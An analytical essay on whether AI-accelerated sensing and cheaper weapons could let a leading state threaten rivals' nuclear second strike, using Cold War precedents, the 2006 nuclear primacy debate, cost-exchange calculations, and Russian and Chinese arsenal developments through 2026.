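Each window of vulnerability would eventually close, but an AI leader might keep opening new ones. If the leader gains a new tracking method every $g$ years and the rival needs $r$ years to counter each one, the rival is exposed for a fraction $r/g$ of the time, as long as $r$ is smaller than $g$. With a new method every five years and a one-year response, the rival is exposed 20% of the time. If AI speeds up the leader's research so that a new method arrives every year, the rival is always exposed to at least one method. The rival's own AI could shorten its response as well, but training crews and building facilities would still take time.

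A rival can avoid this problem by adopting countermeasures before it has evidence that it needs them. Random routes and sealed shelters work against many kinds of sensor, including ones the rival hasn't heard of. But the rival has to pay for this protection all the time, and sometimes there will be no threat to protect against.

### Reacting to the wrong threat

It can be sensible for a rival to guard against a capability that doesn't exist. Suppose a countermeasure costs $c$, an enemy's use of the capability would do the rival harm $H$, and the rival puts the probability of that use at $q$. The countermeasure is worth having if it works and $qH > c$. If the harm would be a thousand times the cost, a probability above 0.1% is enough. Governments that reason this way will respond to many capabilities that don't exist.

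This calculation is reasonable for decoys and tunnels, which cost mostly money, but much less convincing for measures that could start a war. If sending launchers out of their bases gives the leader a reason to strike, $c$ includes that danger too, and the rival should want better evidence before it acts.

The United States once made this kind of mistake. In the late 1970s, many American officials believed that new Soviet missiles could soon destroy most American silos. Fear of this "window of vulnerability" helped drive a massive military build-up. The United States had the best satellites in the world and could count Soviet missiles, but it misjudged what those missiles could do. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses Soviet records to argue that the threat was largely imaginary.

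States also miss real threats. In the early 1970s, American submarines began tapping a Soviet naval communications cable in the Sea of Okhotsk, off the Soviet Pacific coast. The tap recorded details of patrols and maintenance for most of a decade. The Soviet Union learned of it only because Ronald Pelton, a former National Security Agency employee, sold the secret in 1980.

### The late Cold War

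The cable was one part of a much larger American effort. Long and Green describe a network of seabed microphones that used a layer of the ocean in which sound travels long distances with little loss. The microphones could detect a Soviet submarine hundreds of miles away but couldn't locate it precisely enough for an attack. The Americans used these detections to direct the search by aircraft and attack submarines, and an attack submarine could sometimes follow its target for a whole patrol. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled knowing where each Soviet missile submarine was and having an attack submarine trailing those at sea. His confidence is evidence of what the Americans believed, but nobody tested whether they could have sunk the submarines all at once.

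Soviet commanders had some evidence that the Americans were following their submarines. Trailing submarines collided with their targets at least three times in 1970 alone. John Walker also sold the US Navy's code material to the Soviet Union from about the end of 1967 until his arrest in 1985. Owen Coté, whose work on submarine warfare Long and Green draw on, infers from Soviet behaviour that Soviet leaders took the danger seriously even after they moved their submarines closer to home. This is indirect evidence of what they thought. In a later article, Green and Long argued more strongly that Soviet leaders doubted the security of their second strike.

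The Soviet responses were effective but slow. The Delta class of submarines carried missiles that could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet coast, so crews no longer had to pass the American listening posts. The Soviet government approved the missile in 1964, and the first Delta entered service eight years later, in 1972. Walker can't have prompted the 1964 approval, because he started spying three years after it. On land, the government authorised the SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile, in 1977 and deployed it in 1985, also eight years later. That same year it brought into service Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership.

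To catch up, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme in July 1985 to attack mobile weapons. According to a declassified National Security Agency history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50–75% of the Soviet mobile force. That falls well short of a disarming strike, so the programme was aimed at damage limitation.

The main new sensor, a stealthy drone that would watch launchers continuously, was so ambitious that the Cold War ended before anyone could field it. In 1988, an Air Force analysis found that new procedures could retarget ten missiles in just under 12 minutes, but the upgrade arrived only in the 1990s. The Soviet countermeasure therefore stayed ahead of much of the American hardware for at least six years.

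Radio interception may have closed part of the gap. Long and Green cite reports that American satellites located the rail-mobile SS-24 by intercepting signals between the trains and their headquarters. One of their sources is a Russian officer who relied on the Western press. If the reports are right, Soviet crews revealed their positions for years by communicating with headquarters, a practice their commanders could have changed if they had known. The relevant pages of the National Security Agency's history are still classified. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked.

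In 1981 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, launched Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Officers abroad watched for lights burning late in government offices and for unusual efforts to collect blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that his colleagues didn't believe the alarming signs they reported, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them.

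The KGB also ran a computer model that scored Soviet strength against American strength, which was fixed at 100. A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, reported that Soviet officials considered 60 the minimum safe score and that the score had dropped to 45 by 1984. The score was precise, but it rested partly on reports the officers themselves doubted.

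Soviet officials were particularly afraid of the Pershing II, an American missile that arrived in West Germany in late 1983. They believed it could hit Moscow within minutes, but it probably couldn't reach the city, since American officials put its range at 1,800 km. Historians still disagree about how close NATO's Able Archer exercise that November came to causing a war, but the Soviets do seem to have feared a Pershing II strike. At the same time, they had only partial knowledge of the real American progress in tracking their submarines.

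### The 2006 argument over nuclear primacy

In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, Lieber and Press (2006) publicly warned rivals that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy all of Russia's or China's long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike. They set out the technical case in *The End of MAD?* (2006). MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side could destroy the other after absorbing an attack.

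Lieber and Press modeled a complete surprise attack. Russia's submarines were in port, its mobile launchers were in their garrisons, and a gap in its radar coverage kept it from launching in time. They assigned the most accurate American warheads to the hardest targets and the fastest to the forces that could react most quickly. The strike still had a good chance of destroying the whole Russian force when they assumed that American weapons were 20% less accurate, or only 70% reliable, or that Russian silos were 50% harder.

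The reliability result is surprising. The attack used 2,890 warheads against 799 targets, about 3.6 per target. If each warhead independently had a 70% chance of working, even the best allocation would leave about 12 targets standing on average. The model's success must therefore depend on something else, most likely single warheads destroying several targets where launchers sit side by side in a garrison.

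In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*, a set of letters by Lantis, Sauer and colleagues (2007), James Wirtz of the US Naval Postgraduate School disputed the assumption that a US strike would surprise Russia. He argued that Russia's forces might be exposed in ordinary times, but no American president would then have a reason to attack them. A crisis might give a president a reason, but by then Russia would have sent its submarines to sea and dispersed its launchers. Lieber and Press replied that great powers rarely accept being vulnerable in peacetime, and that Russia was especially unlikely to do so after the German surprise attack of 1941. They added that dispersal would protect Russia less and less as its crews lost practice and American sensors improved.

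Wirtz's argument is a good reason to doubt an attack out of nowhere, but it assumes that dispersal would protect launchers and submarines. An AI leader that could track them after they left their bases would have the opportunity and the motive to attack at the same time.

Podvig (2006), in *Open to question*, objected to the evidence about Russia's decline. Lieber and Press had pointed out that Russia had 58% fewer intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union had in its last days. But the United States had halved its own land-based missiles since 1990, and much of the Russian decline therefore reflected the end of the Cold War. Podvig also thought that Lieber and Press had exaggerated the radar gap and that Russian planners expected a period of tension in which they could disperse their forces. Flory, Payne and colleagues (2006), in *Nuclear Exchange*, officially complained for the Pentagon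 that the original article contained "so many errors". The Russian arms-control specialist Alexei Arbatov also took part in that exchange.

Most Russian experts said their country was not vulnerable, but they behaved as if the claim that it was mattered a great deal. Safranchuk's *Beyond MAD* (2006) surveyed the reaction in Moscow to the article making that claim. The nuclear specialists Viktor Esin and Vladimir Dvorkin thought the Americans had underrated Russia's forces. Leonid Ivashov, a retired general, called American primacy a fiction that might become real if Russia underfunded its defence. The strategist Sergei Karaganov suspected the article was meant to trick Russia into wasting money on weapons, or to make it look weak to China. WPS's translated Russian commentary *A Nuclear Storm in a Teacup* dissented and said Russia ought to thank the authors.

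President Putin promised higher defence spending, and his defence minister suggested leaving the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. These statements are weak evidence of what Russian leaders privately believed, because a government with vulnerable forces has good reason to deny it, as does a general who wants a bigger budget to claim that forces are vulnerable. Safranchuk thought that Russian experts worried about American primacy but didn't think it had arrived, and that Russia would restore the balance once it did.

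Beijing said less in public, although its arsenal was far weaker. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, dismissed absolute nuclear hegemony as a fantasy. *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (Blair and Chen 2006), published in the journal *China Security*, argued that American supremacy would make everyone less safe, including the United States, because stability depends on both sides being vulnerable.

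### How the predictions turned out

Lieber and Press listed the reactions that "owls", their term for people who worry about accidental war, would expect from Russia and China. In their reply to Wirtz and Sauer, they endorsed the broad forecast that both countries would feel pressure to enlarge their arsenals and raise their readiness. Twenty years later, that forecast has a mixed record.

| Predicted reaction | Russia by 2026 | China by 2026 |
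|---|---|---|
| More missiles, submarines and bombers | Mostly wrong: the force shrank overall, though missile submarines rose from 9 to 13 | Right: from 18 intercontinental missiles to 132 mobile launchers and hundreds of silos |
| More warheads on each missile | Right: the multiple-warhead Yars entered service from 2010 | Right: some missiles had several warheads by 2015 |
| Higher peacetime alert | Partly right: Russia resumed distant bomber patrols in 2007 and announced constant submarine patrols in 2012 | Partly right: 34 warheads deployed, but 586 still in storage |
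| Readiness to launch quickly on warning | Hard to score: Moscow inherited this option from the Soviet Union | Partly right, according to American assessments |
| Launch authority for lower-level commanders | No public evidence | No public evidence |

In the same exchange of letters, Tom Sauer of the University of Antwerp had predicted the opposite, that neither Russia nor China would take significant countermeasures. He reasoned that neither feared an American attack and that a few surviving weapons would deter one. For over a decade he looked largely right about China. Kristensen and Korda estimated its arsenal at about 290 warheads in 2019, and it grew quickly only after that, to 620 by 2026. Press had guessed in 2006 that Russia would react with restraint and China much more vigorously, which was a better forecast than the one either side published.

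Russia's reaction was restrained mainly in numbers. It also developed new kinds of weapon unlike anything on the 2006 list, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. *Red Glare* (Long, 2018) traces Russia's desire for these weapons, when it already had more than 1,500 deployed warheads, to formative events in Soviet history such as the Second World War.

Lieber and Press underestimated how fast China could adapt. They doubted that it would deploy its new mobile missile, the DF-31, as soon as the Pentagon predicted, and thought China was unlikely to have a survivable force within ten years. The Pentagon later dated the DF-31's deployment to 2006 and that of a longer-range version to 2007, almost immediately after Lieber and Press wrote. It is harder to judge whether these missiles made China's second strike secure.

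A correct prediction doesn't prove that American counterforce caused the response. Podvig argued during the debate that weapons programmes often continue out of institutional habit, and that the people who run them cite foreign threats to justify them. China might have built many of the same missiles anyway.

### What Russian and Chinese sources say now

Official Russian and Chinese statements about survivability mostly concern the weapons that would exploit better tracking. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists missile defences, precise non-nuclear weapons, attack drones and weapons in space among the dangers that deterrence must address, but it doesn't single out AI. In a joint statement of May 2025, Russia and China objected to Golden Dome, the American missile-defence plan, and to American preparations to destroy missiles before launch. Destroying a missile before launch requires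 finding it, so the objection implicitly covers AI-assisted tracking.

China has spoken more directly about AI's role in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over that decision. The agreement doesn't limit the use of AI to look for missiles.

Chinese scholars have been more open about the vulnerability. *China & Nuclear Arms Control* (2009), a Union of Concerned Scientists summary, reports the views of Li Bin and Nie Hongyi. They argued that American submarines in the Pacific had made China's mobile missiles somewhat more vulnerable by shortening the warning time, but that fairly cheap countermeasures could still protect China's ability to retaliate.

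Wu Riqiang of Renmin University was less reassuring in 2020. He modelled an attack on China's arsenal and found that the country's ability to retaliate had never been assured and still wasn't. In his account, China had relied on Washington never being sure it could destroy every Chinese weapon, and Beijing judged that this was enough. AI could undermine that strategy without finding every missile, if an American president believed it had found them all.

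## Enlarging and diversifying the arsenal

A state that can't hide its weapons well enough can build more of them. Suppose one warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a launcher, so that two have a 99% chance. An attacker that aims two warheads at each of 100 launchers has about a 37% chance of destroying them all. If the rival doubles its launchers to 200 and the attacker still aims two warheads at each, that chance falls to about 13%. The attacker can restore it to 37% by aiming three warheads at 111 of the launchers and two at the other 89. This takes 511 warheads instead of the original 200, so the rival's 100 extra launchers force the attacker to add about 310 warheads. The build-up fails if the attacker can add them cheaply enough. Better tracking can also cancel the gain. If it halves the attacker's miss rate from 1% to 0.5% with two warheads per launcher, the chance of destroying all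 200 returns to about 37%.

If a sensing method can expose every launcher of one type, building more of that type does little, and adding a different kind of weapon helps much more. If the attacker has a 99% chance of exposing all the missile trucks but only a 50% chance of exposing a second, unrelated force, its chance of exposing both is 49.5%, even if the second force is small.

Putting more warheads on each missile is cheaper than building launchers, and it mainly helps against missile defences. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers with one warhead each, every launcher has a 1% chance of surviving, and the leader's defences stop 80% of the warheads that the survivors fire. If all these outcomes are independent, the chance that no warhead gets through is about 82%. With three warheads on each missile, it falls to 61%. With 300 single-warhead launchers instead, it falls to 55%, which is only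 slightly better for the rival and requires building and hiding 200 more launchers and training their crews.

Silos can't be hidden, but an attacker has to use warheads against each one, and as many against an empty silo as a full one if it can't tell them apart. Firing two warheads at each of 300 silos would take 600, about a third of the warheads the United States has deployed. A silo adds to retaliation after a surprise attack only if its missile already carries a warhead.

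### What each side pays

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel each unit of spending by the other. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, illustrates it with missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the arms race. If AI lowered the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the ratio would reverse, and a rival that built more missiles would only exhaust its own resources.

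The interceptor in this example becomes a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. In his longer essay, Pimpale gives current American interceptors a 55% chance of success each, so the leader would need six for a 99% chance of stopping one missile. Even after the tenfold cut, those six would cost $6 million, compared with $1 million for the missile.

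A leader that strikes first gets a better deal, because it needs interceptors only for the missiles that survive. Suppose it fires $m$ warheads at each launcher, at a cost of $c_w$ each, and destroys the launcher with probability $p$. For each missile that survives, it needs $k$ interceptors costing $c_i$ each. If a launcher and its missile cost the rival $c_\ell$, then for each dollar the rival spends on launchers, the leader must spend

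$$R = \frac{m\,c_w + (1-p)\,k\,c_i}{c_\ell}.$$

If the leader uses three warheads per launcher, warheads and launchers both cost $1 million, and $p = 0.99$, six interceptors and the original price of $10 million are unchanged, the leader spends $3 million on warheads and an average of $600,000 on interceptors. $R$ is then 3.6, so the rival still has the cost advantage. If AI makes the leader's weapons ten times cheaper, $R$ falls to 0.36. Pimpale's tenfold cut would therefore bring $R$ below 1 for a combined strike and defence, but not for defence alone. The prices are only illustrative, and the formula leaves out the tracking network, which the leader pays for once however many launchers the rival adds.

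It is doubtful that AI could cut costs that much. Pimpale's evidence includes the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 31–51% of their money on making and launching their products and the rest on research, design and administration. Even if AI did all of the research, design and administration for free, the leader in the example would still spend between $1.12 and $1.84 for each of the rival's dollars. To cut costs tenfold, AI would also have to remove roughly 70–80% of production costs. Pimpale thinks AI could remove some of them, because production includes a lot of engineering and paperwork. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand.

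Testing would be harder to speed up. Pimpale accepts that AI-assisted projects would eventually have to wait for experiments. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a task limits how much the whole can speed up. If construction and flight tests take half of a ten-year programme, the programme would still take five years even if design were instant.

The rival's own AI matters too, because the ratio depends on how the two sides' costs compare. Suppose AI halves production costs every year in both countries and the rival is two years behind. The leader would then have a fourfold cost advantage, just above the break-even point of 3.6. Pimpale puts the United States seven months ahead of China today, which would give it an advantage of about 1.5-fold. Russia is in a weaker position than China because it has little AI industry, and Pimpale expects it to rely on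 open models several years behind the best ones.

Decoys help restore the rival's cost advantage. A dummy launcher that costs a fifth as much as a real one still draws three warheads, so the leader spends $15 for every dollar the rival spends on dummies, or $1.50 if the leader's costs fall tenfold. A rival would do better to buy a mix of real launchers and dummies than to spend everything on missiles.

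Cheap attacks on nuclear forces have already happened. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ukrainian drones struck five Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 and destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers. Russia no longer builds the Tu-95, and by early January 2026 it had received only two of the four new Tu-160M bombers due in 2025. Since the attack, it has scattered its Tu-160s among several bases.

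### The Soviet answer to Star Wars

Missile defence is the best precedent for a technology that threatens a country's ability to retaliate, because the United States has pursued it openly for decades and some of the Soviet planning documents are now public. In March 1983, President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars, a research programme on stopping Soviet missiles with weapons such as space-based lasers. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee.

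At first the Soviet Union tried to match the programme. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. But the defence industry saw a chance to get funding for its existing projects, and in July 1985 the government approved two huge research programmes, one for ground-based defences and one for space weapons. The most advanced product was a mock-up of a laser satellite, launched in May 1987. A software error kept it from reaching orbit, and by September all work on its successor had stopped.

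In October 1986, two days after a summit in Reykjavik broke down over SDI, the Soviet Politburo asked for countermeasures to the American system, and it had detailed plans by July 1987. Missiles would burn their fuel faster, leaving less time to hit them, and rotate so that a laser couldn't keep heating one spot. Warheads would manoeuvre or glide. One design gave the heavy SS-18 missile eight second stages, so that it would become eight targets while still climbing. Other projects were meant to attack the American satellites. Most of this used proven technology and was relatively cheap.

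None of the missile countermeasures went into service. They were contingency plans for a defence that the United States never built, and the designers would have fitted them to the next generation of missiles in the mid-1990s. Podvig argues that merely having the plans gave Soviet leaders enough confidence to drop their objections to SDI and negotiate cuts. Pimpale claims instead that the Soviet Union heavily expanded its stockpile in the 1980s in response to American missile defence. But Kataev's papers show that Soviet leaders were extremely reluctant to answer SDI with a larger arsenal. Podvig's evidence is much stronger because it comes from internal documents.

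The Soviet case is less reassuring for a state facing an AI leader. The Soviet Union had an excellent missile industry, and it could delay its countermeasures for about eight years because SDI was moving slowly. In Pimpale's scenario, a leader with strong enough AI builds an effective defence against a weakened retaliation in three to five years. The leader would also be better able to destroy missiles on the ground, where these countermeasures would not protect them.

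### Russia after the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. The United States withdrew in 2002 and then deployed interceptors in Alaska and California. It still has only 44. If each had a 55% chance of stopping a warhead, together they would stop about 24, while Russia has roughly 1,800 deployed. Kristensen and colleagues attribute Russia's modernisation partly to a long-held belief that American defences will in future threaten its ability to retaliate, and partly to a wish for parity and prestige.

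A thin defence matters much more to a smaller force that has already lost most of its missiles. Suppose 13 of China's 132 mobile intercontinental missiles survive a first strike, each with one warhead and no decoys. The 44 interceptors would have about a 38% chance of stopping all 13. If China doubles its force and 26 survive, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,000. China can defeat a defence of this size with a fairly modest build-up.

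In March 2018, Putin presented new weapons that he said American defences couldn't stop. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) reviews what had become of them by late November 2026. The table omits the Zircon, a shorter-range missile that Russia has fired at Ukraine.

| Weapon | How it should defeat defences | Start of work | Record by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
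| Sarmat, a heavy silo-based missile | Up to ten warheads with decoys, and enough range to fly over the South Pole | About 2010 | Two successful flights, at least three failures, possibly entering service |
| Avangard, a glide vehicle | Gliding and manoeuvring inside the atmosphere | 1987, if it descends from Albatros | In service on a few old missiles; performance unverified |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flying low for thousands of kilometres on an unpredictable route | After December 2001, according to Russia | One long flight after many failures; no confirmed deployment |
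| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Travelling under water | Unclear; underwater trials from 2018 | Tested in October 2025; no confirmed deployment |
| Kinzhal, an air-launched missile | Speed | Unclear | Used in Ukraine, which reports intercepting it |

Some of these responses are decades old. Avangard appears to be descended from Albatros, a gliding warhead that Soviet engineers proposed in 1987 to defeat SDI and flew twice in 1990. Russia tested the vehicle again in February 2004, and by then, Podvig notes, officials were presenting it as a response to the new American defence plans. The first regiment to receive Avangard finished re-equipping in December 2021, 34 years after the project began.

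Sarmat was due to enter service in 2018. A failed test in September 2024 badly damaged its launch silo, and Arms Control Today's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* counts the May 2026 flight as only the second confirmed successful test. Satellite images from November 2026 suggest that Russia may be deploying the missile at Uzhur in Siberia.

Russia dates Burevestnik to the American withdrawal from the treaty, according to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has counted at least 13 tests since 2016, with only two partial successes, according to Cole. An explosion in 2019 during work on the missile killed seven people. In October 2025, Russia claimed the missile had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours. At that speed, roughly an airliner's, it would need more than eight hours to travel 8,000 km. Many Western experts think a nuclear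 engine could be highly unreliable, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*. Putin announced in November 2025 that Burevestnik and Poseidon were ready for deployment, but six months later he said work on both was in its final stage.

Even if all of these weapons worked, they would mostly make interception harder, which would not help if an AI leader could destroy them before launch. Satellites can photograph the suspected Burevestnik base, which has nine launch pads beside a warhead store. Sarmat missiles may eventually fill 46 silos and carry up to ten warheads each, for a total of up to 460. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each silo could destroy most of those warheads using only 92 of its own. Russia's mobile missiles would be more useful against a strike before launch, and so would Peresvet, a laser that Russia has given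 to at least five mobile missile divisions, possibly to blind satellites while the launchers move.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, which President Trump announced in 2025, revives the idea of interceptors in space. Russia and China have jointly protested the plan, but neither has announced a build-up that clearly responds to it. China was already digging hundreds of missile silos in 2021, and Putin unveiled new nuclear weapons in 2018, so Golden Dome can't have caused either program, though it could make both governments less willing to stop expanding their arsenals.

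Interceptors in low orbit have an unfavorable cost-exchange ratio because, at any given moment, most of them are out of range of a given launch site. Suppose one in 50 is in range. If the rival adds one missile to a salvo from that site, the leader has to add 50 interceptors for each one it wants to fire at the missile. Even at Pimpale's price of $100,000 per interceptor, that is $5 million to counter a $1 million missile. Pimpale thinks AI could make a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors affordable, of which 2,000 would be in range. That might be plenty for the few dozen missiles he expects to survive a first strike, but a large, intact force launched from a few silo fields could overwhelm them, especially with decoys.

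The Soviet plans of 1987 suggest that Russia would attack the satellites. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, and a Russian satellite apparently linked to the project was spinning out of control by April 2025. In November 2026, Cole reported that, according to German intelligence, Russia could put a nuclear weapon in space within two months. The Kremlin denied this. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable interceptors and tracking satellites at once. It would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites, so Moscow would probably save such a weapon for a war it was already losing.

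### China's build-up

China is enlarging its arsenal faster than any other nuclear state, though more slowly than a few years ago. According to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, the Pentagon believes the stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s by 2024, and that production slowed in 2024. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025. To grow from 620 at the start of 2026 to the Pentagon's projection of over 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 76 a year, nearly four times as many as in 2025. Its pace depends on how quickly it can fill its silos and produce plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

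Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, also put the arsenal at about 600 warheads. They assign 601 to operational forces and think China has made, or is making, dozens more, some of them for the new silos. They also list new silos for the DF-5, an older and larger missile, including a 12-silo field near Yueyang in central China.

Most of the new silos are for smaller solid-fuelled missiles. A draft Pentagon report says China has probably loaded more than 100 DF-31 missiles into its three newest silo fields, according to Reuters, as relayed by the Bosnian newspaper Avaz. Many of the other silos may be empty, but an attacker would still have to use warheads on them. American defence intelligence counts about 400 Chinese intercontinental missiles, no more than it counted a year earlier, and expects up to 700 by 2035, according to the Ukrainian news agency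 UNIAN. Breaking Defense (2025) points out that even the highest projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, would give China about a third as many warheads as Russia or the United States has now, counting retired ones.

Beijing denies that it is racing anyone. Its embassy in Washington says that China keeps its forces at the minimum level national security requires, and The Wire China's *Why China's nuclear ambitions are worrying the world* quotes a pledge never to join a nuclear arms race. Beijing doesn't publish what that minimum is, so these statements are consistent with almost any number of warheads.

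### Why China is building

Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan, in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023), attribute the changes mainly to China's fear for its second strike. They base this on Chinese-language sources in which experts worry about the United States' missile defences, its precise conventional weapons and its greater willingness to use nuclear weapons in a limited way. The numbers support this explanation, because a state with a few dozen exposed missiles had good reason to want several hundred, and extra missiles are very effective against America's 44 interceptors.

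Their explanation fits the timing less well. The United States could plausibly have destroyed China's whole intercontinental force in 2006, when China had 18 such missiles, but the rapid growth began only after 2019. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, offers a reason for the delay, arguing from Chinese sources that since the 1960s China's leaders have sized the force according to who they thought the main adversary was. They built the force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union and came to regard it as sufficient. On this view, American capabilities worried Beijing much more once it expected a hostile relationship with Washington.

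Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on politics. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), he argues that Chinese leaders see a bigger arsenal as a way to make Washington respect China and accept its rise, even though they haven't worked out in detail what the extra weapons would do in a war. This would help explain why China builds so many silos, which are easy to count and hard to protect. But silos also make sense if China wants to make the United States use up warheads attacking them, or if it plans to launch the missiles before an attack lands.

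Taiwan gives China another reason to enlarge its arsenal. American defence intelligence analysts think Beijing could use the higher readiness of its nuclear forces to deter intervention in a conflict over the island. A larger arsenal would also make it riskier for Washington to threaten a small nuclear strike to stop an invasion. The growing number of DF-26 missiles fits this motive well, because they can reach American bases in Asia and on Guam but not the American mainland.

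These motives probably reinforce one another, but they imply different stopping points. If China mainly fears a disarming strike, it should slow down once it is confident that enough weapons would survive, and speed up again when American tracking improves. If it mainly wants status, it should keep moving towards American numbers however well the United States can track its weapons. The slower growth since 2024 fits the fear of a disarming strike a little better, though production problems could also explain it. On balance, American counterforce and missile defence best explain why China wanted more weapons that could survive a first strike, and the worsening relationship best explains why it started building them when it did. Zhao's argument is harder to test because it depends on what a few leaders privately believe. If he is right, an American promise to limit AI-assisted tracking would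 do little to stop the build-up.

### Avoiding both search and interception

A rival could restore its ability to retaliate with only a few weapons if the leader could neither find nor stop them. Poseidon comes closest to this among the weapons Russia has tested. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports a range of over 6,000 miles (about 10,000 km) and a depth of up to 1,000 metres. The submarines *Belgorod* and *Khabarovsk* can reportedly carry six each, and the *Khabarovsk* began sea trials in August 2026.

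Pimpale doubts that Poseidon would add much. It can strike only coastal targets, so the leader could put active sonar near its major ports and keep torpedoes ready there. He also argues that a leader able to find missile submarines could find Poseidon the same way. The submarines that carry it are an even bigger weakness, since Russia plans to base both at the same port in Kamchatka. He seems too confident about the torpedoes, though, because Russia claims Poseidon can travel at up to 100 knots (185 km/h), and a slower torpedo could hit it only by lying in its path.

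Poseidon would also take more than two days to cover 10,000 km at full speed. It could still deter an attack if it eventually arrived, but the leader could use that time to hunt for it, or to threaten the rival's surviving cities unless the rival called it off. Richard Connolly, an associate of the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the *Telegraph* that Russia isn't building many Poseidons and intends them for the worst possible circumstances.

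A nuclear weapon in orbit could come down from an unexpected direction with very little warning. Between 1969 and 1983, the Soviet Union deployed missiles that could send a warhead partway around the Earth to approach the United States from the south, where it had fewer radars. Those missiles sat in silos, so an attacker could have destroyed them before launch. Weapons kept in orbit would not depend on silos, but they would follow predictable paths that other countries can track, and each would pass near a given city only occasionally. A rival would therefore need many of them, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing any nuclear weapons in orbit.

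A rival could try to disguise its bombardment satellites. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might present such satellites as data centres in space, and a defender could do the same. Disguise is much less useful to the defender, because a weapon can't deter the leader if the leader doesn't know about it. Once the rival announced the weapons, the leader would start inspecting the rival's satellites.

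The same problem applies to a nuclear device smuggled into the leader's country in advance. No public evidence shows that any state has done this. The owner would have to leave a nuclear weapon with a small team abroad for years and still be able to reach the team after an attack. If the leader found the device, the discovery could start the war that the device was meant to prevent.

Pimpale also considers bombs that produce unusually heavy fallout. A desperate state could explode them on its own soil and let the wind carry the fallout to the attacking country. He thinks the threat might deter an attack, but most fallout lands close to the explosion, so the state would mainly poison its own people and neighbours. He estimates that anywhere from tens of thousands to millions would die in the attacking country, depending on its precautions. The bombs would also sit at fixed sites, so a first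 strike could destroy them, as it could missile silos.

### How long it takes and what it risks

A state can add warheads to weapons it already has much faster than it can build new ones. The Russian times below come from Kristensen and colleagues, except for Sarmat's start date.

| Measure | Time needed | What the other side can see | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm bombers with stored warheads | Hours or days | Activity at bases and storage sites | It looks like preparation for an attack |
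| Add warheads to submarine missiles | Months | Some activity in port | Each lost submarine costs more warheads |
| Add warheads to land-based missiles | Several years for the whole force | Work at silos and garrisons | Each silo becomes a better target |
| Dig and fill new silos | About four years for China's first 100 or so | Almost everything except which silos are full | The leader may act before they are ready |
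| Build a missile submarine | About eight years from keel to delivery in Russia | The hull in the shipyard | The fleet stays exposed in the meantime |
| Develop a new heavy missile | About 16 years for Sarmat | Flight tests | Money goes into weapons that may not work |

Russia has the most room to deploy more warheads quickly. Its last treaty limit on deployed warheads expired in February 2026, and Kristensen and colleagues say it could deploy up to 60% more by loading stored ones. That estimate dates from 2023 and may be too high, since they now count about 810 stored strategic warheads, enough for an increase of only 45%. Russia is limited more by its factories than by its supply of stored warheads. The war in Ukraine has probably diverted industrial capacity from its missile programme, and one silo field at Kozelsk has received only about two new missiles a year. China has more industrial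 capacity but far fewer spare warheads, so it can build silos faster than it can arm them.

A completed build-up can make war less likely, because it gives the leader less hope of a successful first strike. But the same missiles can look like a first-strike force to the other side. The United States keeps all of its 400 land-based missiles in silos, and attacking each with two warheads would take 800. China has fewer than that now, but an arsenal of 1,000 would be enough. Heavy missiles in silos are the most dangerous choice, because each can carry up to ten warheads that an enemy could destroy with two if it fired first, an advantage it would lose by waiting.

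Other states are already responding to these programmes. Kristensen and colleagues link Russia's modernisation and nuclear threats to decisions by the United States, Britain and France to enlarge their own arsenals. President Macron announced the French increase in March 2026. More American warheads would raise the chance of destroying each Russian or Chinese launcher, which would give both countries a reason to expand their arsenals further.

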